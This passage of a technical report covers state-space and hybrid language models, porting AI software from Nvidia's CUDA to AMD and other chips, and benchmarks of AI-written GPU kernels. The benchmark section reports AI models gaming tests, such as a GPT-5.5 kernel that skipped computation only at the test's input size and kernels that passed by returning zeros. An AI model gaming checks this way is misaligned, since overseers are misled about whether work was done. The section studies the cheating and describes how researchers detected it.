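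In *Mamba-3*, a paper Dao and Gu also worked on, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write that Mamba-2 gave up some expressiveness for training speed and does worse than Mamba when both generate text equally fast.

Successive simplifications also removed the ability to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A model can do this by reversing the sign of its state at every 1, so that three ones take the state from 1 to −1, back to 1, and then to −1. A decay factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the state but not reverse it, and Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on this test. S4 had used complex numbers, which can represent such reversals. Mamba dropped them, partly because they did not help with text and partly because real numbers suit the hardware better, so the loss began before Mamba-2's restriction.

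Mamba-3 restores the ability by rotating the state, and it solves the test perfectly. Rotating B and C instead gives the same result and leaves the matrix form intact. Many Transformers already use a similar trick to represent token positions.

During generation, a model writes one token at a time, so it cannot use the table and must run the recurrence. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba then does about 2.5 calculations per byte of data moved, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix units busy. They therefore developed a version of Mamba-3 that feeds four inputs into each state at once. This turns the update into a small matrix multiplication, with up to four times as many calculations each time the state is read. For a state of 128 by 64 numbers, that is still only about 7 calculations per byte, so most of the chip sits idle, but the extra calculations take little extra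 time and improve the model.

The table compares models with 1.5 billion weights. The times are for one generation step on an H100 with 128 texts at once.

| Model | Average on seven language tests | Extracting facts from documents | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4% | 58.4% | – |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% | 23.7% | 0.203 ms |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4% | 23.4% | 0.156 ms |
| Mamba-3, four inputs | 57.6% | 29.3% | 0.179 ms |

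The four-input version's training kernels take about twice as long to run. None of the redesigns fixed the weakness in the third column. A Transformer can look up any earlier token, but a state-space model has only a summary computed before the question arrives, and no chip or kernel can recover a detail that the summary left out.

### Linear attention

Other researchers arrived at nearly the same design by simplifying attention. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys, applies the softmax and multiplies the result by the values. Without the softmax, the model can multiply keys by values first and get the same result. That product is a table of fixed size, which the model updates for each token, much as a state-space model updates its state. This method is called linear attention, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

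The simplest version adds every new entry to the table and never erases anything. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) lists the main improvements as fixed decay, input-dependent decay, and the delta rule. Under the delta rule, the model looks up what the table already holds for a key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. If the table holds 3 and the new value is 5, simple addition would give 8, but the delta rule adds 2 and gives 5.

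Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with one decay factor per head, as in Mamba-2. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each row of the table, which restores some of the detail that Mamba-2 gave up for speed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared several such designs at 350 million weights and found that Kimi Delta Attention gave the most accurate predictions, while Gated DeltaNet trained fastest. Model builders were willing to accept some loss of speed to recover the detail.

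### Hybrid models in 2026

The usual remedy for weak recall is to keep some attention layers. Dao and Gu tested this on a 48-layer model with 350 million weights. Perplexity was 8.60 with no attention layers, 8.26 with six, and 8.68 for an ordinary Transformer. In Mamba-3's tests, a hybrid with one attention layer for every five state-space layers scored 65.9 percent on fact extraction, compared with 23.4 percent without attention and 58.4 percent for the Transformer.

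Large models now use this mixture. Nvidia describes its biggest hybrid in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen team describes another in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the layer counts of Kimi K3, which it calls the largest open-weight model at the time.

| Model | Date (2026) | Weights | Weights used per token | Main alternative to attention | Full-attention layers |
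|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 550 billion | 55 billion | Mamba-2 | a few |
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | 24 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | 125 billion | 6 billion | Gated DeltaNet | one in four |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November | 80 billion | 3 billion | Kimi Delta Attention | one in four |

According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, the most common share of attention layers in 2026 is about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have made the same change.

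In the most useful comparison of quality, the Qwen team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on the same 480 billion tokens. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 percent on nine tests. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 percent and did better on eight of the nine. A third version, in which three quarters of the layers used ordinary attention over only the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2 percent, so part of the hybrid's advantage may come from limiting full attention, regardless of what replaces it. The Qwen team cautions that the test does not isolate the cause.

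Nemotron 3 Ultra's published dimensions show why hybrids save memory. Each attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, while each Mamba-2 layer stores about 2.1 million numbers regardless of text length. The two store the same amount at 4,096 tokens, but at 1 million tokens, the model's maximum, the attention layer stores over 240 times as much.

Relative speed depends on length in the same way. Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with Llama-3.2-1B, a small Transformer running on well-optimised software. Llama processed prompts faster at every length tested, up to 16,384 tokens. With generation included, the two models took about the same time at 512 tokens, but Llama took seven times as long as Mamba-3 at 16,384 tokens.

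*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives a fairly clean comparison between a hybrid and a Transformer, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active per token. With 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output, the hybrid had 3.3 times the Transformer's throughput. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the hybrid's accuracy was equal or better. At that throughput, a company that spent $1 billion a year running the Transformer on such work would spend about $300 million with the hybrid.

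Larger speedup claims need more caution. Nemotron 3 Ultra had 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6, at similar accuracy, but Nvidia ran its own model on its own serving software and the others on vLLM. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reported up to 7.5 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported only 2.34 times for the newer Super against the same rival, under different serving conditions. The newer Super was also 1.9 times as fast as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is also a hybrid, so using fewer attention layers cannot fully explain the speedup.

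Software for the new layers is still improving, and research tools are spreading. The Qwen team's kernels for Gated DeltaNet ran two to three times as fast as the standard open ones in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five open hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with their training code and intermediate versions, for researchers with modest computing budgets.

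### A change inside the paradigm

If the Transformer counts as a paradigm, the industry has partly left it by adopting hybrid models. But these are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent on the same kind of data, and they are no easier to check than Transformers.

The switch also required fewer changes than a move to logic-based programs would. Most of Mamba's weights are in ordinary dense layers, which GPUs already ran well, and only the recurrence between them needed a new algorithm. Companies could keep their chips, data and most of their software. But Dao and Gu name the tools built around Transformers as a major obstacle to new designs, and they rearranged Mamba's layers partly so that the standard method of splitting a layer across several GPUs would work. A company may not need to train from scratch, since *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how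 to convert a Transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers.

The mathematics also helped, because a state-space recurrence has an equivalent matrix form. Each step only multiplies the state by a decay factor and adds to it, so the third input's effect on the tenth output is a fixed product of decays, whatever the state was in between. A spiking neuron lacks this property because it resets to zero when it fires, so an early spike's effect depends on whether the neuron has fired since. Capsule routing also lacks it because each round recalculates the shares from the previous result. Nobody has found an exact matrix form for either that removes the step-by-step work.

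State-space models therefore give only limited support to the view that existing chips would suit a new paradigm well enough, but they do show that a method's first, slow version can overstate its eventual efficiency penalty. Between 2022 and 2024, two researchers and their colleagues removed most of the penalty without a new chip, first by writing a better kernel and then by accepting a small restriction on the model. A kernel-writing AI could have done the first step, but the second required someone to notice that a recurrence and a form of attention were the same calculation, and to judge which part of the model to give up.

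## Moving AI models from Nvidia's CUDA software to other chips

A company that moves from Nvidia to another chip maker changes the chip but keeps the model, the reverse of what Mamba's designers did. Such moves are useful evidence about co-adaptation because the underlying idea stays the same and the new chip often has similar rated performance. If the model then runs badly, the most likely cause is the software.

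### What CUDA consists of

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for general calculation. It includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, libraries of tuned kernels, and tools for finding errors and measuring speed. CUDA is free, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips. A company that builds on it must either keep buying those chips or port its software to another kind of chip.

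AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offers a similar set of software called ROCm.

| Task | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP |
| Multiplying matrices | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt |
| Passing data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| Matrix decompositions | cuSOLVER | rocSOLVER |
| Finding out where a program spends its time | Nsight | rocprofv3 |

Most AI researchers write only PyTorch, and in principle the same PyTorch program runs on Nvidia's GPUs or another maker's. But large companies also write their own kernels for operations that the standard libraries handle badly, and someone has to port each one. Their engineers have learned from experience which settings make kernels run fast on Nvidia chips and how to interpret Nvidia's profiler, and only part of that knowledge applies to other chips.

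CUDA has also had more users to find its bugs. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis recalls in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) that when it first reviewed AMD's software, it gave the company no chance of catching up because the software was broken. The firm was AMD's top bug reporter for months, and dozens of AMD engineers worked through its reports. Few customers would do that much unpaid testing when they had a working alternative.

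### Translated code that runs slowly

Meta has published the most detailed account of leaving CUDA. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved the training of its recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, from Nvidia's B200 chip to AMD's MI350X. AMD's tools automatically translate CUDA code into HIP, and the translated program usually works but may be slow.

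GPUs run threads in groups that carry out each instruction together. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads, while those on AMD's MI350X have 64. If a kernel hard-codes the group size as 32, the translated version may leave half of each AMD group idle.

Another of Meta's kernels checks whether the row numbers that a model looks up in a table are valid, and counts the invalid ones. In the original code, every thread that found an invalid number added its count to one shared total. The MI350X has eight smaller compute chips with separate caches, and the chips have to coordinate every such addition, so the threads had to wait for one another. Meta's engineers changed the code so that each block of 1,024 threads adds up its own counts first and sends a single number to the shared total. This reduced the number of additions to the total from about a million to about a thousand. With a tenth of the row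 numbers invalid, the kernel's running time fell from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1.

Kernels written in Triton, a more portable language, have the same problem. Nvidia's recent chips have a dedicated unit for fetching data from memory, so kernels run best on them when they request data four to seven steps ahead. AMD's MI350X has no such unit and does best with about two. In one of Meta's attention kernels, engineers adjusted several such settings and replaced one slow function, which cut the run time on the MI350X from 1.47 milliseconds to 0.59 and made the kernel faster there than on Nvidia's B200.

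PyTorch's compiler also contains rules that its developers refined over years on Nvidia hardware. After Zhang and colleagues adapted these rules to AMD hardware, the kernels the compiler generated for a small Transformer still ran 30 percent slower there than on Nvidia's B200.

### The cost of leaving in 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt to measure the problem across whole frameworks. Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020, was a co-author. The team tested how many PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX functions worked on both an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU, and how fast they ran on each.

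The three frameworks have between about 1,100 and 2,900 functions each. The researchers ranked the functions by how often they appear in a large collection of public Python code. From each framework they took the 20 most common functions, plus five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After they removed duplicates and functions they could not test, 63 to 65 remained per framework. For each function, they adapted the framework's own test to run on a single device and timed it three times on an Nvidia T4 and a TPU v3-8. A function counted as a partial failure if it passed some of its tests but not others.

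| Framework | Failed partly or wholly on the GPU | Failed partly or wholly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions timed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that the researchers could time on both chips, 81.4 percent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds to 948 milliseconds. Convolution, which is mostly matrix multiplication, took about one and a half times as long.

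Widely used functions were no more likely to work. Among the 20 most common PyTorch functions, 46 percent failed on the TPU. Across the three frameworks, functions usually failed because nobody had written the necessary kernel. Nearly a third of PyTorch's failures came from number formats the device did not support.

These slowdowns would probably have been smaller in a real training job. The tests were tiny, so sending data to the TPU, or recompiling a kernel for a new input size, could take far longer than the calculations. A long training run spreads this overhead over many steps, as Mince and colleagues acknowledge. The tests also used PyTorch 1.12, TensorFlow 2.11 and JAX 0.4.8, so the figures describe the tools of 2022 and early 2023. Mince and colleagues did not test AMD's GPUs, which are much more similar to Nvidia's than TPUs are.

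On the same two devices, 91.8 percent of the JAX functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU, and square roots ran seven times as fast. The TPU was therefore not generally slower, so most of PyTorch's trouble must have come from its software for TPUs. The comparison is not exact, because the JAX and PyTorch samples contained different functions.

### Google's second stack

JAX and the TPU are the best evidence that a company other than Nvidia can build a full set of AI software. Google designed the chip, the XLA compiler and two frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. TensorFlow came first and was one of the first frameworks to use XLA, but more than a quarter of its sampled functions failed on the TPU. Google's engineers designed JAX, released in 2018, with XLA in mind from the beginning. Mince and colleagues think this explains why JAX did so much better than TensorFlow.

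JAX was also easier to adapt, because it has 1,091 functions to PyTorch's 2,898. Unlike the makers of neural-network chips in the 1990s, Google had a customer from the start, because it could use the TPU in its own services.

A good alternative to CUDA did little to help people who had already written their programs in PyTorch. PyTorch supported XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs, through a separate library that developers added later. In 2023, a laboratory that wanted the TPU's full speed would often have had to rewrite its code in JAX, and its researchers would have had to learn a different style of programming.

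Some outside companies now find the effort worthwhile. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys chips and cloud services from Google, according to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a 2026 report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Meta's two years with AMD

Meta's move is a good test of software because the two chips are so similar.

| | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit matrix calculations per second | 2,300 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
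| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 8 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Data rate to other GPUs in the server, per second | 538 GB | 900 GB |
| Power limit at Meta | 1,000 watts | 750 watts |

Both chips reach full matrix speed at about 280 to 290 calculations per byte, according to the roofline rule, so a program that suits one should suit the other, apart from details such as the caches.

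After the automatic translation, Meta used AI agents to compile the code, read the error messages and make corrections until the program built successfully. If a CUDA library had no AMD counterpart, an agent could write a substitute for the missing functions.

Other agents made slow kernels faster. Meta's engineers worked out by hand what slowed down their most important kernels and wrote instructions for fixing those problems. An agent then measured a kernel, looked for a matching problem in the instructions, rewrote the code, and checked that the new version was faster and gave the same results within a set tolerance. In one attention kernel, the agent found that many threads were adding to the same memory locations, as in the kernel that counted invalid rows. Its rewrite cut the kernel's running time from 32 milliseconds to 14. The kernel had run half as fast as on the B200 and now ran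 15 to 20 percent faster than on the B200. Training of the whole model sped up by 25 percent.

The agents tried dozens of kernels and succeeded on more than 80 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agents cut development time about tenfold.

In the final comparison of ten recommendation models, the AMD chip's speed ranged from 82 to 130 percent of the B200's, averaging 101 percent. Matrix multiplication was still slower on the AMD chip, taking 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Part of this gap is due to hardware, because the chip lacks a 32-bit number format called TF32 and has to emulate it with three 16-bit multiplications. Part is due to software, because Nvidia's cuBLAS library handles matrices of awkward sizes better. The AMD chip made up the difference in other operations, mainly in hand-written kernels that Meta had tuned.

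Meta had fitted its models to Nvidia's chip, and it refitted them to AMD's. On one model, the refitted version ran 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. Kernel tuning produced part of the gain, but about half came from changing how the model trained. The AMD chip's larger memory let Meta process more examples at once and store intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to recompute.

The average of 101 percent makes AMD look slightly better than it is, because Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts to allow air cooling, while Nvidia's standard version runs at 1,000 watts. AMD employees also helped write the paper, and Meta can bargain harder with Nvidia if people believe it can switch to other chips. But Meta now trains models on tens of thousands of MI350X chips, which it would be unlikely to do if they worked badly.

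The move was also slow. Meta began running trained models on AMD's GPUs in 2024, but the 58-author paper on training did not appear until October 2026. Training is harder to port because it needs extra kernels to calculate weight adjustments, and because many GPUs have to stay synchronized. Researchers also start far more training runs than they keep, so the software has to be reasonably fast without individual tuning.

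### Anthropic's three days

In presentations to investors before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had brought one of the company's models to a usable speed on AMD's MI355X in about three days. The usual method, it said, takes 6 to 12 months. Claude ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels with little human help, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report on the slides.

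A note on the slides limits the claim to prompt processing for a single model, and *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) describes the same scope. In prompt processing, a model takes in the user's text. It handles many tokens at once, so most of the work is large matrix multiplication, which AMD's libraries already do fairly well. The three days do not cover training or generating the answer, which is usually limited by memory speed. A usable speed may also be slower than the speed on Nvidia's chips.

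In July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told an AMD conference that one engineer had connected Claude to a rack of MI355X chips and told it to get the machine running, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. The engineer left Claude to work over the weekend and on Monday had a chart showing steadily rising performance. 李 calls this a full adaptation of the chip and its software. If Brown and the slides describe the same work, Claude did considerably less that weekend than his earlier account suggests, according to the note on the slides.

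Claude's speedup also depends on the baseline. Claude was 60 to 120 times as fast as the usual method, which is assumed to take 6 to 12 months. In 2025, the software company Modular gave itself two weeks to reach top speed on the same chip, which none of its staff had used before. In *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355*, Sharpe, Singh and colleagues (2025) say they managed it because Modular had spent several years building software that moves easily between chips. Claude took about a fifth of those two weeks, though the two jobs differed. Modular also sells this software, so it has a reason to advertise a short time.

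Anthropic had several reasons to present the result favourably. It was selling shares, and kernel writing is good advertising for Claude. It is also AMD's customer and business partner. AMD announced in July that Anthropic would install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips. In return, AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. A company would be unlikely to plan for that many chips if it expected to struggle with the software, so the order is stronger evidence than the slides.

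### d-Matrix and Huawei

The startup Infinity says it took even less time, ten hours, to build CUDA-like software for chips from d-Matrix, which makes hardware for running trained models. Both companies benefit from reporting a short time. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations the software covers, how fast they run and how much existing code it builds on. As the AMD cases show, a program that works on a new chip can still be several times too slow.

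DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips is a stronger case, because real users depend on it. The Chinese AI company said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This again involves only running a trained model, so it does not show that Huawei's chips are as good for training.

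DeepSeek also has a motive that Meta lacks. US export rules restrict its access to Nvidia's best chips, so moving to Huawei can make sense even if the software is worse and each calculation costs more. The restrictions also give DeepSeek and Huawei an interest in presenting the move as a success. The case shows that a capable laboratory can leave CUDA under pressure, but not that the move would have saved it money.

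### SemiAnalysis's comparison

SemiAnalysis runs the same models on Nvidia's and AMD's chips and publishes the results. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test based on the work of coding agents, which send long series of requests and reuse up to a million tokens of context. The test runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips, including AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200 and GB300. Most of the tests use the standard public versions of the serving software, so that the results reflect what ordinary customers would get.

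Quilici and colleagues conclude that Nvidia does very well on many leading models, and that AMD does well on some of them in particular comparisons. AMD's disadvantage is therefore now that it does well on fewer models. Customers who need only one well-supported model may do as well with AMD, but Nvidia is safer for those who need many different models.

SemiAnalysis is not a party to the sales, but it sells research and market forecasts on the chip industry and regularly advises AMD's executives. Engineers from both AMD and Nvidia helped build the test.

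In the firm's July article, Shan and colleagues no longer consider AMD's software broken and give the company a great chance of success. They report that fixes to the serving software made one large model up to 18 times as responsive on AMD's chips in under a month. But they say Nvidia's advantage has moved from single kernels to serving a model across many machines, and to the automatic tests that catch errors before they reach customers. For one widely used way of running models on many servers, AMD's network hardware had none of the nightly tests that Nvidia's had.

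Coding agents have worsened AMD's shortage of GPUs for software development, because each agent needs GPUs to test its code and one engineer may run dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers. In July, AMD's managers took machines away from a team that was close to an important testing goal, and the team's progress reversed. When agents write the code, access to chips limits progress more than the number of programmers does. A company with a completely new chip would have even fewer working units to test on.

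AMD also has to repeat some of the work for its next chip, the MI455X, which has a different instruction set from the MI355X and needs its own kernels. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, is very similar to Blackwell. Anthropic's planned 2 gigawatts of AMD capacity will use the newer chips, so Claude's three days of work on the MI355X will only partly carry over.

### Who can afford to leave

The importance of cheaper porting depends on the customer's size. In the example below, a rival's chips cost 20 percent less than Nvidia's for the same peak speed. Porting costs $25 million, for 50 engineers working one year at $500,000 each. Before tuning, the ported model runs at two thirds of its final speed, as in Meta's best-documented case. The other figures are invented.

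| | Large customer | Small customer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost with Nvidia | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Yearly cost with the rival, before tuning | $1.2 billion | $6 million |
| Yearly cost with the rival, after tuning | $800 million | $4 million |
| Yearly saving after tuning | $200 million | $1 million |
| Time to recover $25 million | about six weeks | 25 years |
| Time to recover $2.5 million, if agents do most of the work | about five days | two and a half years |

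The large customer gains by switching even if it has to pay for every engineer. This fits the record, in which Google, Meta and Anthropic had the most to save. For the small customer, CUDA is a real barrier, and a tenfold reduction in the cost of porting could determine whether it switches. In practice, many small customers would pay less for porting because they use popular models that others have already ported.

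The example leaves out discounts, which can be larger than the cost of the software. Fierce Network reports that OpenAI has the right to acquire up to 10 percent of AMD's shares under an agreement to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Shan and colleagues calculate that such terms could eventually return to OpenAI and Meta about 105 percent of what they pay for the hardware. They would receive the full amount only if AMD's share price reaches $600 and they buy enough chips. AMD would probably not offer so much if its customers could switch easily. Shan and colleagues also describe serious problems in manufacturing AMD's new racks, so software is not the only reason for the discounts.

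### The same kind of model on the same kind of chip

Each of these moves took a large neural network from one chip built around matrix multiplication to another. The hardware part of the efficiency penalty was therefore close to 1, and most of the remaining penalty came from software that people or agents could improve. A spiking network or a logic-based program, however, would run its calculations outside the fast matrix units on any of these chips, so porting it from CUDA to ROCm would leave its hardware penalty roughly unchanged.

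Competition may not produce more varied hardware. AMD's MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, and has a unit for fetching data that Shan and colleagues consider almost identical to Nvidia's. Its caches are also more like Nvidia's than those of earlier AMD chips. These changes should make it easier to move existing kernels to AMD, but they also leave customers with two suppliers of similar chips, so a method that runs badly on one will probably run badly on the other.

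Even modest changes to a model can require new software. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, is still a Transformer, but it mixes three types of attention, connects its layers in an unusual way, and routes each token to experts selected from a set of 256. AMD's engineers found that each of these design choices broke an assumption in Megatron-LM, a standard program for training large models, so they had to adapt the software before using it on the MI355X chip.

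Ported code is also easier to check than code for a new AI paradigm. When Meta's agents rewrote a kernel, they could compare its output with the original's, and the B200's speed gave them a target. Claude likewise started with a finished model whose correct answers Anthropic already knew. Someone developing a new paradigm has no such reference. If the first version performs poorly, the kernel may be wrong, the settings may be bad or the idea may not work, and programming faster is not enough to find out which.

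## Tests of GPU code written by AI

Most reports of AI agents moving models to new chips come from companies that benefit from good results. Controlled tests, by contrast, give every system the same tasks, and other people can repeat them. In a typical test, an AI system is given a slow program that defines an operation and must write a kernel that computes the same results faster. Inventors of unfamiliar AI methods would need the same help, because they can usually write a slow version of a new operation in PyTorch but may not be able to write a fast one.

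Without AI, fast GPU kernels arrive slowly. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first fast attention kernel appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and that its version for Nvidia's Hopper chips came two years after the chips did. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), the best kernels still take expert teams months for each new generation of chips.

### KernelBench scores since 2025

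KernelBench was the first widely used test of this kind. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole neural networks. A kernel passes if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs, and the main score is the share of tasks on which a kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch.

With one attempt per task, the best models in early 2025 beat PyTorch on 12 percent of the single operations, 36 percent of the sequences and 12 percent of the whole networks. When a model could revise its code after reading error messages and timings, those figures rose to 43, 72 and 18 percent. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that a shortage of CUDA examples held the models back, because CUDA made up only 0.073 percent of a large collection of public code.

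In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on 56 of the single operations in September 2026. It wrote correct kernels for 91 percent of them, and 22 kernels were faster than both PyTorch's ordinary mode and its compiler, with a median speedup of 1.235x among those 22. GPT-5.6 also solved seven of the eight convolutions in the set. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had failed on a group of 34 convolution tasks even with 100 attempts at each.

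The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, because the GPUs, number formats and programming languages differed. When only the language changed, one open model solved none of the tasks in CUDA and 10.7 percent in Triton. Most of its CUDA failures were in the code that connects a kernel to PyTorch, not in the kernel itself.

### Unfair baselines and fake kernels

A claimed speedup depends on what the kernel is compared with. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and kept the best of five kernels for each task. Under KernelBench's original rules, GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. After two corrections to the rules, they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

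The first correction was to turn on TF32 in PyTorch, a slightly less precise number format that runs on the GPU's matrix units. By default, PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary cores. One line of code switches it to TF32, which can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. A generated kernel that only turned on TF32 had therefore seemed like a major improvement, although any PyTorch user could have had the same gain. With TF32 on for both, GPT-5.5's speedup on sequences of operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88.

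The second correction added hidden tests, because some kernels skipped the computation. The original test inputs were all between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and so leaves such inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had the size used in the test, for an apparent 374-fold speedup. For any other size it ran a proper kernel, so varying the size would not have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed most of the shortcuts.

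Agarwal and colleagues found a different flaw in KernelBench, which accepts errors of up to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, however small the right answer is. One softmax task divides a total of 1 among 393,216 numbers, so each is about 0.0000025 and a kernel that returns only zeros passes. One kernel they collected filled in only 0.3 percent of its output and ran 283 times as fast as the baseline. They became suspicious because no GPU could move the data that fast. Another kernel applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its speedup of 1.74 was believable, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. Measuring errors relative to the size of the right answer catches both kernels.

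GPT-5.5 did beat PyTorch on sequences of operations with 16-bit numbers, which PyTorch sends to the matrix units by default. Its code ran 1.63 times as fast, mostly because it merged steps and so accessed memory less often. Zhang and colleagues did not let the models test and revise their code, which probably lowered the scores. But they compared the kernels with PyTorch's ordinary mode, not with its compiler, which merges many steps automatically.

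### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of the program that uses it. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole. If a part takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If a part that accounts for 30 percent of a program's running time becomes five times as fast, it then takes 6 percent of the original time. The other 70 percent is unchanged, so the program takes 76 percent of the original time and is 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as fast. Even if the improved part took no time, the speedup would be only 1.43.

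Agarwal and colleagues measured where real programs spend their time on an A100. They classed large matrix multiplications, standard attention and convolutions as already close to optimal, and most other arithmetic as open to improvement. The programs spent most of the remaining time copying and rearranging data.

| Program | Already close to optimal | Open to improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model with 70 billion weights, running | 85.9% | 8.9% |
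| Qwen model with 14 billion weights, training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| DLRM recommendation model, running | 37.4% | 58.2% |

To estimate the gain for recommendation models, they wrote 12 new tasks based on typical operations in such models. GPT-5.6 beat the best baseline on five of them, with a median speedup of 1.55. If kernels for five-twelfths of the 58.2 percent sped up by that much, the program would take about 8.6 percent less time. For Transformers, Agarwal and colleagues expect a reduction of about 1 percent. That would save $10 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion a year running them, but it would not change which method is cheapest.

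AI-written kernels could help a new method much more than they help transformers. Experts have tuned the main operations of transformers for years, so little is left to improve, whereas a new method's main operation has no tuned kernel. An AI might write one that is 30 times as fast as the PyTorch version, which is about the speedup Gu and Dao achieved by hand for Mamba. If the operation takes 90 percent of the running time, the whole program then becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.03) = 7.7 times as fast.

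### The same operations on six kinds of chip

A new paradigm might also need a new chip, for which public code is scarce. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written code for both unusual operations and unusual chips. Its 210 operations came from PyTorch's standard operations, Nvidia's cuBLAS library, and the special-purpose kernels in vLLM, a program for serving language models. AI systems had 30 minutes to write each kernel in Triton. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test across combinations of input sizes, number formats and memory layouts.

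Zang and colleagues checked for cheating in three ways. A scanner searched the code for forbidden calls, such as passing the work back to PyTorch. They also ran the code, replaced the kernel with one that does nothing, and ran the code again. If the output was the same, the original kernel had not done the work. On Nvidia's chips, they also checked the hardware log for signs that a Triton kernel had run. In the parts of the test without feedback, these checks caught 43 shortcuts.

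Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest accuracy on an Nvidia A100. Running Claude Opus 4.6, it got 87 percent of the operations right, at an average of 0.78 times the speed of the existing kernels. The same model got only 41 percent right in a single attempt without feedback. Speeds here and below cover only the operations that a system got right.

| Source of the operations | Number | Correct | Speed compared with the existing kernel |
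|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 110 | 92% | 0.86 |
| vLLM | 50 | 68% | 1.02 |
| cuBLAS | 50 | 94% | 0.51 |

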